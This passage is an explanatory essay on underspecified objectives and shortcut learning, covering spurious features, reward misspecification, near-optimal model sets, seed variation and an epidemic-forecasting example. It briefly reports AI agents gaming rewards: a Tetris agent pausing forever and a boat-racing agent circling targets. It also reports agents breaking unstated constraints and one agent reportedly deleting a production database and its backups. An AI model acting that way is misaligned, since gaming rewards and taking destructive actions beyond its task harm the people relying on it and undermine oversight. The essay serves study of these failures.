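# How underspecified objectives make AI systems depend on unintended features

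## Training, testing and the features a model can use

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), Beery, Van Horn and Perona gave a commercial image-labelling service several photographs of cows. The service labelled a cow on an alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For cows on a beach, its five most confident labels included "water", "beach" and "seashore", but not "cow" or any other animal.

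Most photographs of cows have grass in them, so a system that responds to grass will label most of them correctly. Developers of a cow recogniser don't want it to rely on grass, but even a large collection of labelled photographs may not prevent this. Developers define what any AI system should learn through a task specification, which consists of the training data, a score that training should improve, any instructions, and the test that the finished system must pass. The specification always leaves something out, and a system can satisfy it while relying on a property of the input that its developers never meant it to use. Such a system works until it meets inputs where that property no longer predicts the right answer.

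### How training fits a model

A model, in machine learning, is a function that turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a label. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, and a large neural network has billions of them. Developers collect examples, each consisting of an input x and the right answer y, and choose a loss ℓ, a formula that gives a high number for a bad answer and a low one for a good answer. Training then repeats one step many times: run the model on some of the examples, compute the average loss, work out which small change to each parameter would lower it, and make that change. For a model f and n examples, training drives down the quantity

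(1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Agents are systems that act over a series of steps, such as playing a game or steering a robot. They usually learn from a reward instead. Developers write a function that scores what happens, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The reward is supposed to measure how close the agent is to solving the problem, but it can measure this badly. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), a survey of such failures across the field, mentions an algorithm that learned to pause a game of Tetris so that it never lost.

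Neither the loss nor the reward measures which features a model used to reach its answer. If the model labels a picture of a cow correctly, the loss is low whether the model relied on the animal or on the meadow behind it.

A feature is any property of the input on which the output can depend, such as the outline of an animal, the texture of its coat, the colour of the lower half of the picture, or a photographer's watermark. A deep neural network computes its own features from raw pixels, and some of the useful ones are patterns so fine that people can barely see them. An intended feature is one the designers want the decision to depend on. Grass is an unintended feature for recognising cows, and its link with cows is a spurious correlation, meaning it holds in the training data but not in general.

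### What an ordinary test measures

A model with enough parameters can reach a low loss on its training examples by storing the answers, so developers hold some examples back and test on those. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this division of the data the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends. The practice owes part of its standing to research funding. In the late 1980s DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, began scoring the projects it funded on held-out data for shared, concrete problems, to find out whether they were making progress (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025, *The Benchmarking Epistemology*).

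When developers split one collection at random, the result is an in-distribution test: the held-out examples come from the same source as the training examples and have the same make-up. The average error on them estimates the expected error,

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

which is the average error the model would make over an endless supply of further examples from that source. (The ℓ used for testing may differ from the one used for training.) Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions for trusting the estimate. The held-out examples must have played no part in building the model, they must be independent draws from one fixed distribution, and there must be enough of them.

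If these conditions hold, the score is a valid measurement of expected error on that source. The claim "this model recognises cows" is broader and needs a separate argument that the photographs in the collection adequately represent the task. Suppose that 97 of every 100 cow photographs in a collection show grass, and that no other photograph does. A rule that answers "cow" whenever there is grass misses three cows in a hundred during training and about three in a hundred on the test, because the random split put about the same proportion of grass on both sides. Doubling the collection would make the error estimate more precise but would not improve the rule.

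The problem starts with a distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a system receives in use and those it was trained on. Cows on a beach are an obvious example. Other shifts are hard to notice, and Geirhos and colleagues suggest looking for them by training a second classifier to tell the training inputs from the new ones. If it succeeds, the two sets differ. Even a shift that seems mild can increase error substantially. When Beery and colleagues tested a classifier on wildlife cameras in the American Southwest, its error rose from 19% at the sites used in training to 41% at new sites in the same region. *WildIng* (2026) presents a model designed for the larger shift between regions.

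### Stars and moons

It is hard to tell which features a model could have used to classify real photographs. Geirhos and colleagues therefore built a toy problem in which those features are known. Each image contains either a star or a moon. In the training images, the stars appear only at the top right or bottom left, and the moons only at the top left or bottom right. The stars are also larger, so they contain more white pixels. The researchers trained a standard network with three fully connected layers, in which every unit of one layer feeds every unit of the next.

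The network easily sorted new images with the same arrangement. When the researchers broke the link between position and category, its accuracy fell to chance. It had learned where stars and moons appear but nothing usable about their shape.

At least three rules solve the original problem, and they come apart only when somebody changes the images in a particular way:

| Rule | Training images | In-distribution test | Only positions varied | Only sizes varied |
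|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| Number of white pixels | correct | correct | correct | fails |
| Position | correct | correct | fails | correct |

All three rules score the same on the training images and the in-distribution test, so more tests of that kind cannot distinguish them. The last two columns are stress tests, which are designed to reveal which features a model relies on rather than to measure its average score. Each stress test reveals reliance only on the feature it varies. A developer who suspected that the network was counting pixels, and who varied only the sizes, would not have detected a problem with the position rule.

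According to Geirhos and colleagues, a good test under shifted conditions meets three requirements. The shift should be clear, the test should have a well-defined right answer (a test on images of random noise has none), and it should be hard for most current models. The last requirement is there because time is limited and many of the countless possible shifted tests would be uninteresting.

The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, a plain-language account by three of the same researchers, points out that position and shape are equally valid solutions under the training set-up, so there is no reason to expect a network to use shape rather than position. People expect it to use shape because they sort objects by shape themselves. The type of network also helped to determine the outcome. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every place in the image, so its design would have prevented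 it from relying on position. Researchers use the term inductive bias for whatever makes a training procedure more likely to produce one solution than another that fits the data equally well.

The researchers put the misleading pattern into the images on purpose, so the example explains how the failure arises but is not evidence of how common it is. Its main use is to sort decision rules into nested classes. The widest class contains every possible rule from images to labels, including useless ones such as answering "star" whenever the image has a white pixel, which fails because moons have white pixels too. A smaller class contains only the rules that label the training images correctly. Some of these fail on new images of the same kind, and removing them leaves the rules that also pass the in-distribution test. Rules based on shape, pixel count and position all belong to this smallest class,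 but only the shape rule is intended. A shortcut is a rule that passes the in-distribution test but fails when conditions change. A task is underspecified when many models pass that test but behave differently under other conditions.

Which rule counts as intended depends on people, as Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge. Anyone can state the intended rule for telling stars from moons, but nobody can write it down for a hard problem such as recognising any cow in any photograph, which is why people use machine learning. The examples therefore have to convey the intended rule, and they do so only as far as they separate it from other rules the model could learn.

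### Why a shortcut is different from overfitting

Overfitting is the older and more familiar failure. An overfitted model depends on accidental details of individual training examples, such as a speck on one photograph of a cow. New photographs lack the speck, so the model scores well in training and badly on held-out examples, and the gap between the two scores reveals the overfitting. More data from the same source usually helps, because such details rarely repeat.

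A shortcut depends on a regularity found throughout the data source. Held-out examples from that source share the regularity, so there is no gap between training and test scores, and further examples also fit the shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues report that opportunities for shortcuts do not disappear when a dataset grows by orders of magnitude. They also object to calling the result a failure to generalise, because the model does generalise, but in an unintended direction. The position rule, for example, still works for new stars and moons in the old places.

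A test designed to catch overfitting can still miss a shortcut. *Position* (2025), a paper on evaluating generative AI, contrasts the usual random split with tests in which no test example may closely resemble a training example. This requirement guards against memorized answers. But an image of a new cow in a new meadow could meet it, and a model that identifies cows by the grass around them would still label the image correctly.

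### Horses, rats and tanks

Psychologists met the same difficulty in animals long before neural networks. The best-documented case is Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin whose owner, Wilhelm von Osten, had taught it to answer sums and other questions by tapping a hoof. In September 1904, a commission found no trickery. That month, a writer in the *Frankfurter Zeitung* suspected that the horse had learned to pick up faint sensory signs of when to start and stop tapping, which was "something quite different" from what von Osten had tried to teach it.

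Oskar Pfungst's *Clever Hans*, first published in German in 1907, reports the experiments that identified the cue the horse was using. When Pfungst held up number cards for the horse to read, 98% of 42 answers were right if the questioner knew the number and 8% of 49 if nobody present knew it. When the horse wore large blinders, 89% of 56 answers were right if it could see the questioner and 6% of 35 if it could not. The horse stopped tapping when the questioner's head jerked slightly upward, which questioners did without noticing as the taps reached the expected number. Pfungst then made the movement deliberately. He asked the horse to add 3 and 4, kept still until the fourteenth tap, and got fourteen as the answer. He got similar results in 26 trials of this sort.

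In an earlier round with smaller blinders, the observers could not decide in 39 of 108 trials whether the horse had seen the questioner, and the horse answered 72% of those correctly. Von Osten had counted such trials as ones in which the horse could not see the questioner, which would have made it appear to need no visual sign. A stress test that only partly removes a cue can make a subject that depends on the cue appear not to need it.

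The evidence for the rats is much weaker. According to Geirhos and colleagues, rats in a maze seemed to distinguish subtle differences of colour, which was surprising because rats have crude colour vision at best. The rats were smelling the paint, and they lost the ability once the experimenters controlled for odour. The only source given is a conversation with the researcher Nicholas Rawlins in the early 1990s, which Rawlins confirmed by email in 2019. According to The Gradient, the laboratory was at the University of Oxford. There are no trial counts to check, and *When Models Take Shortcuts* exaggerates the story by stating that rats perceive no colours at all.

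The tank story is probably untrue. In its usual form, the US Army trains a neural network to find tanks among trees, and the network passes a test on held-out photographs but fails on new ones because all the tank pictures were taken in the same weather. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects retellings that disagree about the decade, the army, the number of photographs and whether the network relied on cloud, shadow, time of day or how the film was developed. None can be traced to a primary source. In some, the network fails on ordinary held-out pictures, which would make it a story about overfitting. The earliest printed version, from 1992, is by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, and *Detecting Tanks*, a separate search for the origin, quotes them calling it a "legend" even then. The story probably began with the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who recalled suggesting at a talk in the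 1960s that a tank-detecting network had only separated a bright picture from a dim one. There is no record of anyone confirming this.

*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* also argues that the story exaggerates the danger. Developers now routinely brighten, darken and crop training images at random, and they start from networks trained on large and varied collections, so a modern image classifier is unlikely to rely on overall brightness. This argument is good for brightness but weaker for features that remain after these changes, such as a meadow.

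The same essay includes a case described by the machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich, who led a project to recognise 54 classes of insects from photographs of specimens in alcohol. The specimens were in boxes sorted by class, and student workers photographed one box at a time. Bubbles formed in the alcohol and differed from day to day. The classifier did surprisingly well, but a saliency map, which marks the parts of an image that most affect the output, showed that it was using the bubbles rather than the insects. Photographing the specimens in random order would have broken the link between bubbles and class.

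## Why an objective and its data leave several solutions open

The insect researchers did not want a classifier that relied on bubbles, but neither their loss function nor their photographs ruled one out. To prevent it, they would have had to think of bubbles beforehand. People who specify a task cannot foresee everything, and their data cover only some of the conditions in which others will use the system.

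### What the writer of an objective omits

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that earns reward for moving a box across a room, with a vase of water in the way. The reward depends only on the box, so breaking the vase doesn't reduce the reward. If the direct path is even slightly better for moving the box, training will favour it. An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment implies indifference to all the others, even if the designers never intended that.

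The designers could add a penalty for breaking the vase. But the robot could also short out an electrical socket or damage a wall, and nobody can list every such accident, so Amodei and colleagues consider penalising any change to the environment. Such a penalty is hard to define. If it grows with the difference between the room now and the room at the start, the robot also has a reason to stop people from changing anything. Comparing the room with what it would have been had the robot done nothing avoids that problem, but doing nothing can be harmful if the robot is holding a heavy box. The measured difference also depends on how the designers describe the room, since a spinning fan can count as either unchanging or constantly changing. Each of these fixes requires the designers to decide again what matters.

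Lawyers and economists know this difficulty from contracts. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The parties don't mean it to require delivery after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or payment for rotten peas, but the agreement states neither exception. People routinely find it impossible to write a complete contract, which would cover every possible circumstance.

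Most of the reasons contracts are incomplete also apply to machine learning. People cannot think of every contingency, and working out the unlikely ones may take more effort than it seems worth. Some things that matter to the parties cannot go into a contract because no court could verify them. Similarly, developers may care about a quality that nobody knows how to turn into a working reward. Gaps can also be deliberate. The parties to a contract may expect to renegotiate once they know more, and developers may plan to revise a reward after seeing what it produces. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

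Contracts work despite their gaps because law and custom supply the missing terms. A farmer who agrees to sell peas knows they shouldn't be rotten, even if the contract doesn't say so. A network that starts from random parameters and learns from labelled photographs has no such background knowledge. Language models have some of it because they learn from enormous amounts of human writing.

### Omitting something and rewarding the wrong thing

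An objective can also reward behaviour that its designers do not want. OpenAI once trained an agent to play a boat-racing video game, using the game's points as the reward. The designers wanted the agent to finish the race, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield recount that it never did, because it earned more points by circling around targets.

The box-moving objective has a different fault, because it leaves out the vase. The effect of this omission depends on whether avoiding the vase reduces the reward. If the robot can go round it just as quickly, both paths get the same reward and training may produce either. If going round takes a second longer and speed affects the reward, the robot has to break the vase to get the highest reward, and the omission has the same effect as rewarding the wrong thing.

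Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analyse the case in which the things an objective omits compete for limited resources with the things it includes. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and prefers more of each, but the objective includes only some of them. Their first theorem is that if optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise an included attribute, and get a higher score, so the process would not yet have settled.

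One example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, so utility is the sum of the four. Because attention is limited, the squares of the four cannot add up to more than 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the objective, because diversity is costly to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure.

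Suppose that the four attributes start at 2, 2, 6.8 and 6.8, for a total of 17.6, and that none can fall below zero. Raising the first two at the expense of the others increases the total at first, up to a maximum of 20 when all four are at 5. But the objective counts only the first two, revenue and engagement quality, so its score is then 10 and can still rise. The score reaches its maximum of 14.1 when those two are each about 7.1 and the other two are zero. The total is then also 14.1, lower than at the start, although someone who stopped early would have concluded that the objective worked.

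The first theorem does not imply that the final state is bad, since the lowest possible value of an attribute may be tolerable. A second theorem gives the conditions under which every incomplete objective eventually does harm. Roughly, the conditions are that no attribute can grow without limit while overall utility stays above a given level, and that the omitted attribute can fall far enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that a person who revises the objective at intervals can end up better off, which supports planned revision.

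Learning the reward from people's choices does not necessarily avoid the problem. People value some states for themselves and others for what they lead to. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves, for a simple example, that even slightly confusing the two when learning the reward can produce an objective that is severely misaligned rather than incomplete.

### What prompts leave unsaid

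Developers who build on a language model write much of the specification as a prompt and expect the model to infer the rest from common sense. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested this expectation in *What Prompts Don't Say*. They collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, advising travellers and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated ten of the requirements for its task and omitted the other ten, and the researchers checked how often the output met each of the 20.

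In 41.1% of cases, the model met an omitted requirement at least 98% of the time. This share was highest for format requirements, at 70.7%, and was 22.9% for requirements that apply only in certain situations, such as warning a traveller about the weather. When the model's default behaviour happens to match what the developer wants, a developer who tries a few examples can easily mistake an incomplete prompt for a complete one.

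A model update can change default behaviour even when the prompt stays the same. When Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of the same models, performance fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of the requirements omitted from the prompt, almost twice the share for stated ones. One update of OpenAI's GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to produce text that a reader could skim. Performance on stated requirements could also fall by 19% as their number grew, so stating every requirement was not a good solution. These models date from 2024 and early 2025.

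More recent work tests agents, which can do damage as well as write unsatisfactory text. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, adapted 48 computer tasks and wrote seven versions of each. One version was complete, and in the others the goal, the context or the constraints were either vague or missing. They ran five models, among them GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in four different harnesses, the software that supplies a model with context and runs its tools. These are the averages for the complete version and the three versions with something missing:

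| Missing from the instructions | Completed the task | Kept to the constraints | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

A missing goal is easy to notice because the work does not get done. When the constraints were missing, the agents completed as many tasks as before, so measuring only completion would not have revealed the problem. The researchers deliberately supplied tools that broke the constraints and scored the agents against rules that the instructions no longer contained, so the 4.7% is not an estimate for ordinary office work. The agents also rarely asked questions, and Huang and colleagues estimate that fully answering every question they did ask would have raised the 4.7% only to 9.4%.

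Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, studied agents that maintain software and servers. They worded each of 69 tasks in 32 ways, varying how clearly the instruction identified the action, the target and the possible damage but keeping the correct action the same. Across five combinations of agent and model, the agent affected the wrong object or did more than the task needed in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which it acted. Only two of the 32 wordings fully stated both the action and the target, and the researchers had turned off requests for confirmation, so these rates apply to unsupervised work on mostly vague instructions. Agents also do such work outside experiments. In 2026, an agent at the company PocketOS was reportedly working on a task in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for trials, when it deleted the production database and its backups.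 The instruction had not restricted it to staging.

An AI system can discover some of the requirements that its instructions omit. A user who asks an agent to delete old documents to free up space does not want to lose active projects or files without a backup, and the agent could check for both. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) built 205 such scenarios and tested 16 models on them. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of the scenarios. The study included only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed, so models probably do better on everyday requests. A language model's background knowledge therefore fills some gaps in a specification, but developers cannot tell from the specification which ones.

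### The near-optimal set

Models that learn from labelled data have no written instruction to interpret, but their specifications have gaps too. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, gave the general account. They call the whole procedure that turns data into a finished model a pipeline. The pipeline chooses a model f from a class F, which contains every model that its design can represent. It chooses by approximately minimising the predictive risk R_P(f), which is the expected error of the previous section, with P standing for the source of the training data. Let R* be the lowest risk that any model in F can reach, and let ε be a small tolerance. The near-optimal set is then

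F* = {f in F : R_P(f) ≤ R* + ε}

D'Amour and colleagues do not formally define the tolerance and refer only to models with similar risk. In practice, the size of the test set limits how small the tolerance can be. If a model gets 10% of 10,000 test examples wrong, its measured error rate has a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, so differences in risk much smaller than that are hard to detect.

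The equation x + y = 10 has infinitely many solutions, and checking a proposed solution more carefully does not reduce their number. Adding a second equation, such as x − y = 2, leaves only x = 6 and y = 4. Similarly, when a network has more parameters than training examples, many different settings of those parameters normally fit the training data.

Suppose F* contains two models with the same risk, one that uses the intended feature and one that uses a shortcut. A procedure that ranks models only by risk does not distinguish between them, so which one it returns depends on other factors, such as the random starting values of the parameters, the order of the examples, the size of the training steps or when training stops. Developers usually choose these for convenience. The pipeline may therefore not return the intended model, even if it is as accurate as any other.

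D'Amour and colleagues call the result an arbitrary choice from F*, in the sense that the choice has no connection with what the designers require. Some members of F* are still far more likely than others because of the procedure's inductive bias. *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) describes underspecification as the gap between the requirements developers have in mind and those the pipeline enforces.

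A large near-optimal set is a problem only when its members differ in use in ways that affect the application, as in the following examples.

### Forecasting an epidemic from its first weeks

D'Amour and colleagues begin with a standard model of an infectious disease, which divides a population of N people into those who are susceptible (S), infected (I) and recovered (R):

dS/dt = −β(I/N)S

dI/dt = β(I/N)S − I/D

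dR/dt = I/D

Here β is the transmission rate and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. The researchers generated an epidemic from these equations and fitted β and D to the number of infections in the early period. Because the data came from the model, the model was exactly right, and they only had to recover β and D.

Early in an epidemic almost everyone is susceptible, so S is close to N. The second equation then reduces to

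dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D) × I

and infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. The early counts determine this difference but not the two numbers in it. A disease with β = 0.35 that lasts ten days grows at 0.35 − 0.1 = 0.25 a day. A disease with β = 0.75 that lasts two days grows at 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25 a day.

The forecasts diverge once the supply of susceptible people starts to run down. Infections stop rising when each infected person passes the disease on exactly as fast as people recover, which happens when S/N = 1/(βD). Dividing the second equation by the first and integrating gives the share of the population infected at that moment:

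1 − (1 + ln(βD)) / (βD)

The two diseases compare as follows, starting from ten infected people in a city of a million:

| | β = 0.35, D = 10 days | β = 0.75, D = 2 days |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate at the start | 0.25 a day | 0.25 a day |
| Time for infections to double | 2.8 days | 2.8 days |
| People infected on day 20 | about 1,500 | about 1,500 |
| People each case infects at the start (βD) | 3.5 | 1.5 |
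| Share still susceptible at the peak | 29% | 67% |
| Share infected at the peak | 36% | 6% |

On day 20, nobody could distinguish the two diseases by the number of infections. At the peak, one has about 356,000 people infected at once and the other about 63,000, which matters to anyone planning hospital beds.

D'Amour and colleagues fitted the parameters by gradient descent, the step-by-step method described in the previous section, starting from different guesses for D. The fits matched the early data equally well but gave widely different forecasts, and in one pair the predicted peaks were orders of magnitude apart. The range of forecasts also depended on the distribution from which the researchers drew their guesses, so an analyst who reported the spread of many fits as the forecast's uncertainty would partly be reporting their own choice of starting points.

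More frequent or more accurate counts from the same early weeks would only make the estimate of 0.25 more precise, so epidemiologists use other kinds of information. Studies of patients show how long people remain infectious, and if the answer is ten days, β must be 0.35. Data on how often people meet one another help estimate β directly. Later counts would also distinguish the two diseases, but by then a forecast would be much less useful.

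### A thousand genetic scores

D'Amour and colleagues also give an example with real data. A polygenic risk score predicts a trait such as a person's height or disease risk by adding up the effects of many genetic variants. People tend to inherit neighbouring variants together, so the variants fall into clusters whose members are almost interchangeable as predictors. It is hard to tell which variant in a cluster has a biological effect and which ones are merely inherited with it. Researchers commonly keep one variant from each cluster and drop the rest.

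D'Amour and colleagues used the UK Biobank, a large British health study, to build 1,000 scores for the pressure inside the eye, choosing different representatives for each score. They trained the scores on a predominantly British group, and all 1,000 did about equally well on held-out people from that group. The scores differed far more in performance on participants whom the researchers classed as non-British.

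A score's performance on the British group only weakly predicted its performance on the non-British group. The rank correlation was 0.135 (95% confidence interval 0.070 to 0.20), where 1 means identical orderings and 0 means unrelated ones. One of the 1,000 scores used the representatives that a popular genetics program selects by its standard rule. It did slightly better than most on the British test and no better than the others on the non-British one. Some scores did transfer acceptably, but a researcher with only the British data could not have identified them.

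These linear models are much simpler than neural networks. D'Amour and colleagues give a mathematical result for a random-feature model, a network with one hidden layer. Its first-layer weights W are random and fixed, and training adjusts only the output weights θ, so the prediction for an input x is θ·σ(Wx), where σ is a simple nonlinear function. If there are more hidden units than training examples, many choices of θ fit every example exactly, and training picks the smallest. Two such models can be trained on the same data with independently drawn W. As the networks and dataset grow very large, the models' errors on new data from the same source become indistinguishable, but their predictions differ almost as much as that level of error allows. For either model, some small shift of the inputs roughly triples its error and hardly affects the other's. This is a worst case, because finding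 the shift requires knowing the model's weights, but it shows that two models with the same test score can have entirely different weaknesses.

### When the best score requires the wrong feature

In all these examples, a good model was among those with the best scores, but this is not always the case. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural conflict, in which getting the best possible score on the training distribution requires using a spurious feature. Their example is pictures of skin with ink marks.

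Dermatologists sometimes draw around a suspicious mole with a violet surgical marker before they photograph or remove it. Winkler and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, tested how these marks affect a neural network approved in Europe as a medical device for recognising melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The network had been trained on more than 120,000 images. The researchers photographed 107 harmless lesions and 23 melanomas, first without ink and then with it.

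The network raised false alarms for 17 of the 107 harmless lesions when they had no ink on them and for 58 when they did. When the researchers cropped the inked pictures to remove the ink, false alarms fell to 3. The network detected 22 of the 23 melanomas in the set without ink, and all 23 in the inked and cropped sets. Because the lesions were the same each time, the increase in false alarms with ink is good evidence that the ink affected the diagnosis. Cropping also removed the surrounding skin, so removing the ink may not explain the whole drop in false alarms.

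Ignoring ink can make a model less accurate, because ink in the training images records the judgement of a doctor who may have known things the image does not show. Suppose the image settles the diagnosis for 90 of every 100 lesions and leaves the other ten at even odds. Doctors who know the patients' histories have marked the cancerous ones among those ten. A model that ignores ink will misclassify five lesions in 100, while a model that uses it can classify them all correctly. With a tolerance of one percentage point, every model in the near-optimal set uses ink. But the system is supposed to help with the diagnosis, so it may receive an image before any doctor has judged the lesion, and the ink will be missing or will mean something else.

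The stars and moons of the previous section are the opposite case, because a model that uses only shape loses nothing.

It is unclear which description fits the commercial network. Winkler and colleagues suggest that the network may depend on ink because ink was especially common in the melanoma images used for training. If the lesions themselves contained enough information for the best possible score, this dependence resulted from underspecification, even if ink and cancer were correlated in the data. A strong spurious correlation creates a conflict only if the spurious feature also improves the best achievable score.

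The two problems need different remedies. If the problem is underspecification, developers can add a requirement that selects among the near-optimal models, in principle without lowering accuracy on the original test. D'Amour and colleagues found an example in hospital records. A network that predicted acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead used the time of day when staff took measurements, which depends partly on hospital routine. When they trained a network without the time stamps, it scored the same on the ordinary test.

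In a conflict, such selection fails because every model with a near-optimal score has the defect. Developers have to change the data so that the feature no longer predicts the answer, or change the objective so that it penalizes using the feature. Winkler and colleagues recommend keeping ink out of pictures intended for a network. In *Skin Deep Unlearning*, Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei (2021) consider it unrealistic to change every dermatologist's habits, so they changed the objective instead.

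They first recreated the bias in a public collection of skin images by removing images of harmless lesions marked with ink and duplicating those of marked melanomas, so that every marked lesion was a melanoma. They then gave the network a second output for detecting ink, and trained the shared layers to make this output fail while the first still gave the diagnosis. This notably reduced the effect of ink on the same 130 lesions. The method required every training image to be labelled for whether it showed ink, information that neither the diagnoses nor the original loss supplied.

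Removing a conflict should lower the score on the original test, because using the unintended feature still raises that score. A developer who accepts a repair only if test accuracy stays the same will therefore reject the repairs that remove the conflict.

### Retraining with only the seed changed

Developers rarely know the near-optimal set of a large network and cannot write it down, but D'Amour and colleagues proposed a way to sample from it. They train a model several times with the same data, design and settings, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the starting values of the parameters and the order of the examples. They then confirm that the models score practically the same on the in-distribution test, which places them all in the near-optimal set. Finally, they compare the models on stress tests relevant to the application.

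Some variation between models is inevitable, so the researchers check three things. The differences between models should be large on the stress test compared with those on the ordinary test. The ordinary score should not predict the stress-test score. If it did, the models would not be equivalent, and a stricter tolerance would have excluded the worse ones. Finally, the differences should be systematic rather than a result of small samples. To assess this, the researchers compare them with the variation that would appear if errors were distributed randomly across the models.

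The kidney network, for example, used records from 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Hospital staff usually take routine blood samples in the morning, while patients who need closer monitoring may have extra tests at other hours. The time of a test and the tests done with it therefore indicate how worried the staff are, but this pattern may not hold at another hospital. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 networks, using five seeds for each of three types of recurrent unit, the component that carries information from one time step to the next. The networks scored between 34.59 and 36.61 on the ordinary test, using a measure that combines how many cases a network detects with how many of its alarms are correct.

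The researchers then moved every measurement in the test records to a different time of day, and in another version also removed blood tests with no direct bearing on the diagnosis. Scores fell, and the networks differed more from one another. Two networks of the same type that differed only in their seed changed their decisions in different numbers of cases, and mostly for different patients or at different times. The specification did not set how much a network should rely on hospital routine, so this depended partly on the seed. The researchers found the same pattern in image classifiers and in the language model BERT.

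Seed variation also affects comparisons between models. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) notes that in medical imaging, two training runs of the same model can differ by a statistically significant amount, so a similar difference between two separate models may be due to the seeds. Its simulations show that accounting for seed variation raises the amount of evidence needed to claim that one model is better.

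A wide spread in the retrained models' stress-test results is good evidence of underspecification, because a structural conflict should give every model a similar defect. A narrow spread is harder to interpret. If all the models do badly, there may be a conflict, or the near-optimal set may contain an intended solution that training never reaches. Removing the suspected feature and retraining, as in the kidney study, helps distinguish these cases. If all the models do well, the result applies only to that stress test. D'Amour and colleagues warn that changing the seed explores only a small part of the near-optimal set, so the method underestimates the problem.

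*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the word predictions of models that differed only in their seed. The predictions diverged early in training and then slowly converged again, except in the smaller models. The larger the model, the faster they converged. But two models can agree because both have learned the same unintended rule, so their agreement doesn't show that they learned the intended one. This limit matters more for large language models because their predictions do converge.

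Repeated answers from a single finished model can also agree when the request is underspecified. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) reports an experiment in which language models wrote programs from descriptions that lacked necessary details. The researchers sampled ten programs for each description from a standard set of short Python problems. Depending on the model, all ten programs behaved identically for 50.3% to 73.0% of these descriptions, so a user relying on disagreement to reveal an unclear request would have had no warning in those cases.

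## Why training settles on the shortcut

Training reaches some models in a near-optimal set more often than others. The same shortcut can appear in run after run, even when the intended feature predicts the labels better. A calculation with two features shows one way this happens.

Let the label y be +1 for a cow and −1 for any other animal. A shape feature always equals 0.5y, so it identifies every animal correctly. A background feature equals 2y in 95% of cases and −2y in the rest, which are cows on beaches and other animals on grass. The model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results:

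f = w_shape × shape + w_background × background

The model answers "cow" if f is positive. The product y × f, called the margin, is positive when the answer is right and grows as the model becomes more confident in that answer. Training lowers the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−margin)), the usual loss for problems with two classes.

### From the first step to the limit

At each step, gradient descent changes a weight by the learning rate times the average, over the training examples, of

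y × feature / (1 + e^margin)

The division gives more influence to examples the model gets wrong. The weights start at zero, so every margin is zero and each example's contribution is multiplied by one half. The product y × feature is always 0.5 for shape and averages 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 2 = 1.8 for background. The first step therefore sets the shape and background weights in the ratio 0.5 to 1.8.

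A feature contributes its weight times its value, so the contributions of shape and background are in the ratio 0.25 (0.5 × 0.5) to 3.6 (1.8 × 2), and the model's prediction always follows the background. The model is right on 95% of the training data and would be right on 50% if backgrounds were random. Using shape alone would give 100% in both cases.

Background outweighs shape because its values are larger. If both features had the value +1 or −1, the first training step would set the weights for shape and background in the ratio 1 to 0.9, and shape would decide every case. A feature's size affects both the change to its weight and its contribution to the output, so making a feature four times as large gives it sixteen times the influence.

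Later steps correct the error, but slowly. With a learning rate of 0.01, training proceeds as follows:

| Steps | Contribution of shape | Contribution of background | Accuracy in training | Accuracy with random backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.018 | 95% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.4 | 2.6 | 95% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 million | 7.0 | 1.5 | 100% | 100% |
| 100 million | 11.6 | 1.5 | 100% | 100% |

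The model starts to rely more on shape than on background after about 9,400 steps. A developer who was satisfied with 95% accuracy and stopped training before then would have a model that relies on grass.

If training continued forever, the weights would keep growing, but their ratio would approach that of the maximum-margin classifier. This is the classifier with the smallest weights, measured by the sum of their squares, that gives every example a margin of at least 1. Here the two conditions are

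0.5 × w_shape + 2 × w_background ≥ 1

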